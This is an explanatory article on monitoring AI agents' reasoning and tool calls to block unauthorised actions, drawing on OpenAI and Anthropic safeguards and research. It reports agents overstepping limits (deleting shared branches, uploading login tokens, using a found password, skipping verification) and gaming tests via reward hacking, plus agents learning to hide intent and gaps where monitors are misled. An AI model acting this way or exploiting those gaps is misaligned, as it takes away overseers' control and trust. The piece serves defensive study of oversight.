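# Chain-of-thought monitoring to block unauthorised agent actions before they run

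## How an agent's action can be checked before it runs

Chain-of-thought monitoring means supervising an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Many language models write such reasoning, called a chain of thought, and a separate model, the monitor, can check it for signs of trouble. The practice is especially relevant to agents, which are language models that carry out a task by repeatedly calling tools, for instance to run a command, fetch a web page or make a payment, and reading the results.

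Agents sometimes go further than their users allowed. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a safeguard in its coding agent, lists cases from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent overstepped while trying to finish the user's task. One proposed safeguard is a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and the tool call that follows, and blocks the call if they show that the agent lacks permission.

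### The agent loop

A language model does not run anything itself. It produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, acts on that text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the limits on files and network access, and the user's request.
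2. The model reads the prompt and writes its reasoning.
3. The model then writes either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a shell command and the folder to run it in.
4. The harness runs the call and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The model reads the longer prompt and decides on its next step.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex records the reasoning, the call and the output as separate items in that order, so the reasoning and the call exist before the call has any effect on the computer. The call is pending until the harness runs it, and a check can be made during that time. How much of the reasoning a check can read depends on who operates the check. Codex keeps a readable summary on the user's side and encrypts the underlying reasoning, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

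A pre-execution check holds a pending call until it is approved or refused. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach, but must request approval for any call that would cross the sandbox's boundary. The harness can send that request to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer returns a decision with a rationale, and the harness then either runs the call or passes the refusal back to the agent. In Claude Code, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run immediately, while shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to a model that acts as a classifier.

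Most actions therefore never reach the reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. They keep the reviewer separate from the main agent because training that agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its checker the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, while Anthropic's classifier gets only the user's messages and the tool calls.

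After-the-fact review checks the record of actions once they have run and raises an alert if something is concerning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for the company's strongest models. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

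Review after an action has run can be fast enough to interrupt an operation that unfolds over hours, but it is too slow to prevent a single deletion or payment. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Reviewing the full sequence afterwards does, however, let an investigator see what a series of harmless-looking calls added up to. An organisation can check actions both before and after they run. OpenAI (2026) describes doing this for its own staff's use of Codex, combining approval at the sandbox boundary with logs that a second AI system searches when a security alert comes in.

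### Where permission comes from

A monitor that looks for missing permission needs some definition of permission. It can check what the user said, what the operator's rules allow, and what access the agent has. The operator is the company or person that deploys the agent.

AI developers rank the people who can give instructions. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, lets operators adjust the model within Anthropic's bounds and users adjust it within the bounds set by the operator. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar "chain of command" running from OpenAI through developers to users. Anthropic wants its models to treat instructions that arrive by other routes, such as in an email, a document or a tool's output, as information and not as commands. The distinction matters because an attacker can plant instructions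 in material the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection.

Users rarely specify everything they permit. When they haven't said whether an action is allowed, the model should, under OpenAI's Model Spec, keep its actions proportionate to the goal, avoid irreversible steps and avoid causing unpleasant surprises. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that the new version gives clearer guidance on authorisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi points to a new line against getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action.

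Anthropic's classifier interprets the user's words more strictly. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than an instruction to act.

Access is the source most likely to mislead, because an agent can often do things that nobody has allowed it to do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an AI office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent took only seconds to skip the request form and try to grant the access directly. It was able to reach the system it called, but no one had told it to use that system. Security engineers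 call a trusted component a "confused deputy" when someone steers it into using its privileges for the wrong party.

When an operator deliberately gives an agent access to a system, that is some evidence that the agent is permitted to use it. For example, an operator who gives an agent the login for a reporting system presumably wants it to use that login for reports. There is no such evidence when the agent merely comes across a password.

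An unauthorised action is one that the user's instructions and the operator's rules do not permit, whatever led the agent to take it. The causes Anthropic lists are overeagerness, honest mistakes (such as when the agent mistakes a shared resource for its own), prompt injection, and a model pursuing its own goal.

### The found password

An invented example shows what information a monitor has. A user in a company's sales department asks an agent to repair the weekly revenue report, which has stopped updating. The operator has given the agent the report's source code and a login for the sales database. The agent runs the report and finds that one query needs figures from the billing team's database, which rejects the login. It searches a shared configuration folder and finds the billing team's database password. It then writes a tool call that would log in with that password and rerun the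 query.

The call is pending. Neither the user nor the operator has said anything that covers the password, so the call is unauthorised, though its purpose is exactly what the user asked for. Before the call, the agent might have written any of the following:

- An admission: "This password belongs to the billing team and nobody gave it to me for this job. It would get the report working, so I'll use it."
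- An argument: "The user wants the report repaired, and the report needs billing data. The request covers whatever access the repair takes, so I may use this password."
- Silence on the point: "The database rejects the report's login. The configuration file has credentials that should work. I'll connect with those and rerun the query."

The tool call is identical in all three cases. With the admission, a monitor that reads the reasoning can see directly that permission is missing. With the argument, it has to judge whether the inference holds, and may wrongly accept it. When the reasoning doesn't mention permission, it still shows where the password came from, but the monitor has to work out for itself that no one granted permission. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the tool call also needs a rule for cases where they conflict.

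Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The company's classifier blocks this behaviour because the tokens might belong to a different task.

### From a judgement to a block

Monitors make two kinds of mistake. Suppose one checks 1,000 pending calls, and careful reviewers later establish that 50 of them were unauthorised:

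| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised calls | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Permitted calls | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted calls that the monitor blocks: 19 out of 950, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of unauthorised calls that it lets through: 10 out of 50, or 20%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, here 80%. The two rates have to be read together, because a monitor could have a false positive rate of zero by blocking nothing, or perfect recall by blocking everything. Even a low rate can produce several errors when an agent makes hundreds of calls.

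Published figures depend on how researchers decided which calls were permitted. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions, which is its recall on that set. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which suggests a false positive rate of about 0.9%. But a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was acceptable, so some of the apparent false positives may have been correct refusals. The same researchers warn that people approve commands they do not fully understand, and Anthropic found that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts.

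A monitor can also return a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, instead of a verdict. The operator sets a threshold, and the harness blocks every call that scores at or above it. For example, a monitor might give the database login 90 when the reasoning contains the admission, 60 when it contains the argument and 35 when it doesn't mention permission. A threshold of 50 would block the login in the first two cases but not the third. Lowering the threshold to 30 would block it in all three, but would also block every permitted call that scores from 30 to 49.

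If the table above came from a threshold of 50, lowering it to 30 might block 46 unauthorised calls instead of 40, but also 95 permitted calls instead of 19. The false negative rate would fall from 20% to 8%, and the false positive rate would rise from 2% to 10%. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so reducing both takes a monitor that better separates unauthorised calls from permitted ones. A fair test of whether reasoning helps therefore compares recall with and without the reasoning at the same false positive rate.

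Anthropic's classifier does not use a numerical score. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A slower second pass then reconsiders only the actions that the first pass flagged.

### What follows a block

When an action is blocked, the harness can tell the agent why and let it try something else. Both Claude Code and Codex do this, and both instruct the agent not to work around the refusal. The agent in the password case could restore the parts of the report that need no billing data, or draft a request to the billing team. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent took a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials and asked the user a question after the other 3. Seven denials is a very small sample, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that across OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

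Asking the user can supply the missing permission, but only if the user has the authority to grant it. Someone in sales, for example, may have no right to share the billing team's password. Codex lets a user overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if OpenAI's policy, or the operator's version of it, does not let users override that kind of denial.

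Retries also give an agent more chances to find a call that the monitor will allow, so both products limit them. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. Codex aborts the turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

### Three positions

Developers and researchers disagree about what a monitor should read and when it should act. Some think it should read the agent's reasoning along with the pending call and use both to decide whether to block the call. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this position with its view that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Others think the monitor should judge the call without the reasoning, because the agent's explanation could persuade it to approve a call it should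 block. Anthropic adopted this approach for Claude Code. A third position is that software should set in advance what the agent can reach, and models should review the record afterwards.

People who favour one of these approaches often see the others as complementary. Anthropic describes blocking actions and monitoring reasoning this way. Trębacz and colleagues want chain-of-thought monitoring alongside their reviewer, because a model that hides its intent could submit a request that looks harmless. Srikumar and Nguyen accept sandboxes and other fixed limits, but also want monitoring to catch failures that nobody predicted when setting those limits.

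## The case for reading the reasoning and blocking on it

Some forbidden actions look just like permitted ones. Suppose the agent repairing the weekly revenue report never finds the billing team's password, and instead edits the report's source code to fill the gap with last month's billing figures. The operator gave it that code to work on, so a monitor that saw only the edit would take it for an ordinary change to a query. But the agent might have just written in its reasoning, "I can't get the real figures, but the report will load if I reuse last month's, and nobody will check." A monitor that read this would have good grounds to block the edit.

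An action can be unauthorised because of its purpose, which may appear only in the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that falls for a prompt injection and writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." Without the reasoning, the transfer could pass for one the user wanted. Because the reasoning comes before the tool call, a monitor that reads it in time can block the transfer.

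Korbak and colleagues also explain why an agent might be so candid. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final results. That training may penalise a final answer that shows bad intent, but it puts little direct pressure on the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. This does not hold for an ordinary chat model asked to think aloud, because its training shapes the reasoning like any other output.

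### From the reasoning to a decision

A monitor built on this idea would handle each pending call as follows:

1. The harness holds the call and sends the monitor the user's messages, the operator's rules, the agent's reasoning, and the call with all its arguments.
2. The monitor picks out what the agent wrote about permission: what it means to do, whether it thinks it may, and whose approval it is relying on.
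3. The monitor checks those statements against the call.
4. It checks both the statements and the call against the record, meaning what the user and the operator have actually granted in their messages, rules and access settings.
5. It allows the call, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or to a slower and more careful model.

Developers have already built parts of this. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental tool from Meta that compares the whole trace of an agent's planned and observed actions with the user's stated objective. On Meta's own test of attempts to hijack an agent's goal, it had a recall of over 80% and a false positive rate below 4%. The comparison can detect hijacking because a hijacked agent pursues someone else's goal. But an overeager agent is still pursuing the user's goal, so a monitor that compared its actions only with the objective could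 easily let it use the password it found.

*AIRGuard* (2026) comes closer to step 4. Its guard checks each proposed action against the task, the operator's policy, the agent's earlier steps and a running record of the authority the agent holds. The guard escalates if that authority does not cover the action's effect on its target. The agent may use material from any source in its reasoning, but that material cannot by itself justify an action beyond the authority the task was meant to carry. A monitor that reads reasoning has to apply the same rule to what it reads. Otherwise an agent could write "the user approved this" and the monitor would treat that sentence as evidence of the approval.

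An approval must also apply only to the call it was given for. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes a design in which the software computes a digital fingerprint of the complete call and ties the user's confirmation to it. If the agent then changes any argument, such as the recipient of a file, the confirmation lapses.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The monitor looks for places where the reasoning, the call and the record do not fit together.

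The clearest case is an agent that writes that it lacks permission and makes the call anyway. The monitor needs little judgement, because the agent has already said that the call isn't allowed. But the monitor does have to read the reasoning to the end. An agent may wonder whether it is allowed to restart a server, look up the operator's rules, find that it is, and go ahead. A monitor that blocked on the first expression of doubt would penalise agents for checking their permissions.

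An agent can also describe one action and attempt another. It might write that it will list the old files in a folder, then send a command that deletes them. The mismatch could be concealment or a mistake, such as a wrong flag in a shell command, and the monitor doesn't need to determine which. It should base its decision on what the call would do, because many mismatches are trivial and stopping them all would block a lot of permitted work.

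Finally, an agent can claim a permission that is not in the record. The agent in Anthropic's log that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared repository may have believed it had approval. If so, its reasoning would have matched its call, and only someone who checked the instruction could have seen the error.

### The found password again

The monitor would treat the three versions of the original password case like this:

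| What the agent wrote | Reasoning compared with the call | Comparison with the record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission: nobody gave it the password for this job | They conflict | No one granted the password | Block |
| Argument: the request covers whatever access the repair takes | They agree | The claimed permission is missing | Block, or escalate if the request is ambiguous |
| Silence on permission | They agree | There is no claim to check, and no one granted the password | Block or escalate |

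A monitor that compared only the reasoning with the call would catch the admission and miss the other two. The agent that argues its way to the password wrongly concludes that it has permission and acts accordingly, so the monitor would find no contradiction between its reasoning and its call. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* instead determines authorisation from information that the agent cannot alter, such as the purpose of the task and the permissions attached to each piece of data. It does not rely on the model to notice a conflict or report its reasoning faithfully.

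When the agent says nothing about permission, none of the three disagreements occurs, and a monitor could judge the call against the record just as well without seeing the reasoning. The log of the agent's earlier file searches even shows where the password came from.

The agent's reasoning helps most when the record doesn't address an action or appears to permit it, as with the edit that reuses last month's figures. It can also settle ambiguous cases. If a request is vague and may not cover the billing database, the agent's own statement that the request doesn't cover it is useful evidence.

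Considering why an agent acted can also mislead a monitor. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tests AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about the outside text that influenced an agent's action and cancels the pending call if it flags a problem. The test used 24 authorised actions and 24 matching unauthorised ones. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the authorised actions and 21 of the unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48. In a separate evaluation, switching it on cut successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but also cut the agent's score for useful work from 60% to 28%. The samples are small, and AgentWatcher is only one monitor, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could also mistake outside influence for a lack of authorisation. "I'm doing this because the website told me to" is generally alarming, but it is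 fine if the user asked the agent to follow the website's installation guide.

### The experiment behind the idea

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, provided the evidence that launched this approach. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model during its training. The model worked as a coding agent that had to add a feature to software in each task, and it earned a reward if the result passed a set of automated tests. This left room for reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing the intended work.

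Two hacks spread to nearly every task. In one, the agent exploited a bug that let it exit the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both left distinctive strings in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search and use the results to score their monitors.

The monitor was GPT-4o, which was weaker at programming than the agent and had no special training. The researchers prompted it to check whether the agent had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded something to get past them. They gave one version of the monitor only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and gave another the agent's reasoning as well. They also tried a still weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, with the reasoning included.

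| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, actions and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The gain was largest for the early-exit hack. In one example, the agent wrote that a real solution would be hard and that exiting early was "unnatural but tests might pass". Baker and colleagues suggest that such statements help to produce the hack, because a language model tends to continue text in a way that fits what came before. Once it has written that it will try to skip some tests, a hack becomes a more likely next step than an honest fix.

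The monitor with reasoning may have achieved part of its higher recall by flagging more readily. Precision here is the share of a monitor's flags that the text search confirmed, and it does not give the false positive rate. The figures imply that for every 100 hacks, the actions-only monitor caught 60 and raised about 14 unconfirmed flags, while the monitor with reasoning caught 95 and raised about 28. Some of the unconfirmed flags were correct, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the search covered only two kinds. Later experiments compare monitors on more equal terms.

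In both of the missed hacks that Baker and colleagues print, GPT-4o noticed the hack but excused it. In one, the agent had also written some working code, and the monitor concluded that everything was in order. In the other, the monitor decided that the skipped tests covered only optional features. The researchers used the first prompt they tried, and they expect a stricter prompt, or a vote among several runs of the monitor, to do better. GPT-4o-mini often failed to return a verdict, so its poor recall may reflect trouble with long prompts more than an inability to recognise cheating.

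This was a test of detection, and the monitor blocked nothing. Staff used its flags to find and repair faulty tasks. A second experiment, with a less advanced agent, came closer to blocking. GPT-4o read only the reasoning and rejected any solution that looked like a hack, and the agent tried again, up to 32 times. Few hacks got through, but by the middle of training the agent often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything acceptable. (When the researchers went further and penalised the agent in training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to hide its intent.)

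The monitor in this experiment also had an easier task than a permission monitor has. The prompt stated that hacking the tests was never acceptable, so the monitor didn't have to check what the agent had been told or by whom. A permission monitor would have to check that to decide whether an agent may use a database password, for example.

### When an agent has to write its reasoning down

Four months later, Korbak and 40 other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published their joint position paper. They recommended researching this kind of monitoring further and investing more in it, as an addition to other safety methods. Their argument depends on why a model writes down its reasoning.

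A model sometimes has to write out its reasoning to complete a task. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, in which information passes upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. Results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through text that the model writes and then reads. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning, which acts as working memory. Because models learn from human text, they normally use this memory in a way that people can understand. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks require this sort of extended planning, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself to an outside computer without anyone noticing.

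In other cases a model does not need to write out its reasoning but tends to do so anyway. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unseen, but a lack of bad signs is then only weak evidence that the model is behaving well. The tendency could also weaken, for example if developers penalise long reasoning or if a model becomes aware of the monitoring.

Catching an agent that uses a password it found depends mostly on the agent's tendency to write out its reasoning. The agent has to work out why the login failed, find another password and write a command. A capable agent might need little or no written reasoning for that, and it never has to consider whether it is allowed to use the password. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. They add that even on a hard task, the agent may write out only the innocent part of its reasoning.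 The argument from necessity therefore supports monitoring less for overeager actions than for elaborate sabotage, and the case for monitoring overeager actions rests on how often agents happen to mention permission.

As models improve, they can do more without writing out their reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that before developers can base a formal safety argument on monitoring written reasoning, they need ways to measure which dangerous things a model can do without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that they also track the reasoning's legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the steps that led to the answer). It warns that developers could lose readable reasoning altogether by changing training rewards or adopting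 designs in which models reason internally without words.

### Who can read the raw reasoning

This works only if the monitor gets the reasoning the agent actually wrote. As of late 2026, the companies that develop the leading closed models have that text, but their customers do not.

*Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but Anthropic's newer models return no readable reasoning by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text from customers and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement.

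All three companies also send customers an encrypted form of the reasoning, so that the model can continue it at the next step. The restrictions in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* largely prevent operators from passing this to a separate monitor when they use the company's latest models. The encrypted reasoning works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it, and only those two models can read it. To turn one of them into a monitor, the operator would have to change the standing instructions or earlier messages, which makes the request fail by default. OpenAI removes the reasoning if a customer switches to a less capable model or another model family, and from GPT-6.2 onwards also if the customer edits the earlier conversation. It describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on the output of another.

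Access used to be somewhat wider. In October 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and that customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, in rare cases, could contact the sales team. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, objects that summaries leave users and outside auditors unable to examine a model they depend on. But there is a safety argument for withholding raw reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that developers who show it to users will want to train it to look presentable, which could teach models to leave out the statements a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way.

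An operator outside these companies could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who host its open-weight model how to pass on the raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not provide for the models it hosts itself. The operator could also use summaries instead. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but in a long passage about repairing a report, a remark such as "nobody gave it to me for this job" might not count as one.

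The remaining option is for the developer to run the monitor on its own servers, as OpenAI can when it investigates alerts about its strongest models. The developer would have the reasoning, but it would know only what the operator had included in the conversation about permissions. For example, it would not know that the sales department has no right to the billing team's database unless someone had told it.

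## The case for judging the action without the reasoning

If an agent can argue itself into using a password it found, the same argument might persuade a monitor that reads it. The fullest published example of a monitor built to avoid this is Claude Code's auto mode, in which Anthropic's classifier approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions by late November.

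An agent trying to justify a call might write that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, or that the files it is about to delete are its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager agents and honest mistakes, and in both cases the agent may well believe its justification. A monitor reading the reasoning would then find no hostile plan, only sensible-looking problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised.

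### Evidence that reasoning can persuade a monitor

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) provides some independent support for this worry. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, by rewarding it in one setting for complying with harmful requests and in another for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more justifications for doing so. In one case it wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness.

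The monitor, which was the original version of the same small model, judged whether each answer followed the principles. Howe and Carroll counted the answers that the monitor correctly flagged when it saw only the principles and the answer, but approved once it also saw the reasoning. That number rose during training in every setting. It did not rise with a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the reasoning misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

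So the danger is real for weak monitors and looks small for stronger ones, at least when the model they are watching is also weak. Howe and Carroll reply that developers usually monitor with small models to save time and money. Escalating doubtful cases to a larger model may not help, because a small monitor misled by the reasoning won't flag the case as doubtful. Their count doesn't give the net effect of showing the monitor the reasoning, because it leaves out any answers the monitor judged better with the reasoning than without it. The test also used single answers to questions, with no tool calls. Auto mode launched with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its classifier, which is far more capable than Llama 3 8B, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent's explanations would mislead it.

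### From tool call to verdict

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder from checking because the user can review them later through version control. Users can exempt other commands by writing rules that always allow them. Auto mode suspends any rule it identifies as broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because otherwise the calls that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

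For the remaining calls, the harness cuts the transcript down to the user's messages and the part of each tool call that the computer would execute. It removes even the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls.

Anthropic removes tool results to protect the classifier from prompt injection. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never sees the file, but it sees the attempt to send the keys, which goes beyond the user's request whatever prompted it. Because the agent still reads tool results, a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

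The drawback of this protection is that the classifier can't see where the agent got its information. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent looked up the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job could belong to someone else. But the classifier can't see the list the agent was working from, so if the user never named the job, it can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

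Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, the classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent loads when it starts work. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the software checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar check on whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository. The company added much of this context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's overall miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the new facts come from software and not from the agent's account of events, they add context without giving the agent another chance to persuade the classifier.

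According to the same documentation, the classifier no longer receives read-only lookups, which leaves a gap. If the agent found the billing team's password with the ordinary file-reading tool, the classifier would receive only a login with a password the user had never mentioned.

The classifier runs in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the classifier writes no reasoning. If it flags a call, it rereads the same shortened transcript in the second stage and reasons carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

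In both stages, the classifier has to work out what the call would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action. In another incident from the log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification. Auto mode blocks this because it could affect shared infrastructure, and the calls alone are enough to reveal the problem.

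The classifier then compares the action with a list of block rules, of which Anthropic supplies more than twenty, and with a shorter list of exceptions. Next, it checks whether the user authorised the action. Under Anthropic's current rules, the user must have described the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch of code, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. Some blocks are absolute, meaning that no statement from the user can lift them. The built-in one covers sending data outside the user's trusted systems.

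Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that a condition has been met. The classifier rereads these limits from the transcript each time, so a limit may be lost in a long session if the harness compresses the conversation and drops the message that set it.

Delegation also makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second agent's "user messages" are the first agent's instructions. Everything the second agent does could then look authorised, even if the real user never asked for it. The classifier therefore checks the task at handover, when it can still compare the instructions with what the user wrote.

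In most sessions, the agent now receives only the name of the rule that a blocked call broke. The agent usually has to retry once after a wrongly blocked call, which is why Anthropic thinks users can tolerate some false positives. The limits of 3 blocks in a row and 20 in total still apply, but when an unattended run reaches one, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue instead of ending the run.

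### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions, first for the quick stage alone and then for the two stages together:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Permitted calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
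| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Unauthorised actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. It therefore lowers the false positive rate but can only raise the false negative rate. If nearly all of the 10,000 real calls were authorised, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of them, and adding the second stage cut that to about 40. The second stage also released 39 (4%) of the 982 data leaks that the first stage had caught.

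It did worse on overeager actions. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine got through. The first stage alone had missed three or four. (Anthropic reports a miss rate of 6.6% for that stage, which falls between the two, and does not explain why.) So the second stage released five or six of the roughly 48 overeager actions the first had caught, more than a tenth.

The sample of overeager actions is very small. If the classifier missed nine out of 52 such actions drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate would be roughly 9% to 30%. The same calculation for the 1,000 leaks gives about 4% to 7%, but those cases are synthetic, and many are obvious attempts to send secrets to a stranger.

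Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample isn't random and contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the classifier could do better on it than on new cases.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". It considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action themselves. Few people may be that careful. In a later Anthropic experiment, the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did.

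### The comparison of inputs

Anthropic chose to give the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, based on both argument and tests of two alternatives. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on the overeager actions. When it left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages as a compromise.

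The first of these results is the most direct evidence Anthropic offers for hiding the agent's text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time and reported only their joint effect. The tool results might have caused all of the harm, since they can be long and full of irrelevant material. It is also unclear whether "messages" included the agent's hidden reasoning or only the text a user would see. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Only the second reason is an argument against reading the reasoning in particular.

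Anthropic gave no figures for either alternative, and with 52 actions, a few changed verdicts could produce a visible drop. A more informative experiment would add only the reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer does read the agent's visible updates and the tool outputs. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, though they do not trace this to a particular input.

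### Mistaking weak evidence for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would do something dangerous, such as force-push, delete something or change infrastructure. It then classified the command as authorised because something in the conversation resembled permission, without checking whether that permission covered this particular action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code), and the classifier counted this as consent to a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to later actions too.

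Hiding the agent's text does not prevent this kind of error, because the misleading evidence comes from the user's own words and the classifier constructs the bad argument itself. The error rates are consistent with this, since the second stage, in which the classifier reasons, releases overeager actions that the first stage caught. But the second stage also no longer has the instruction to err towards blocking, so the reasoning may not be the only cause.

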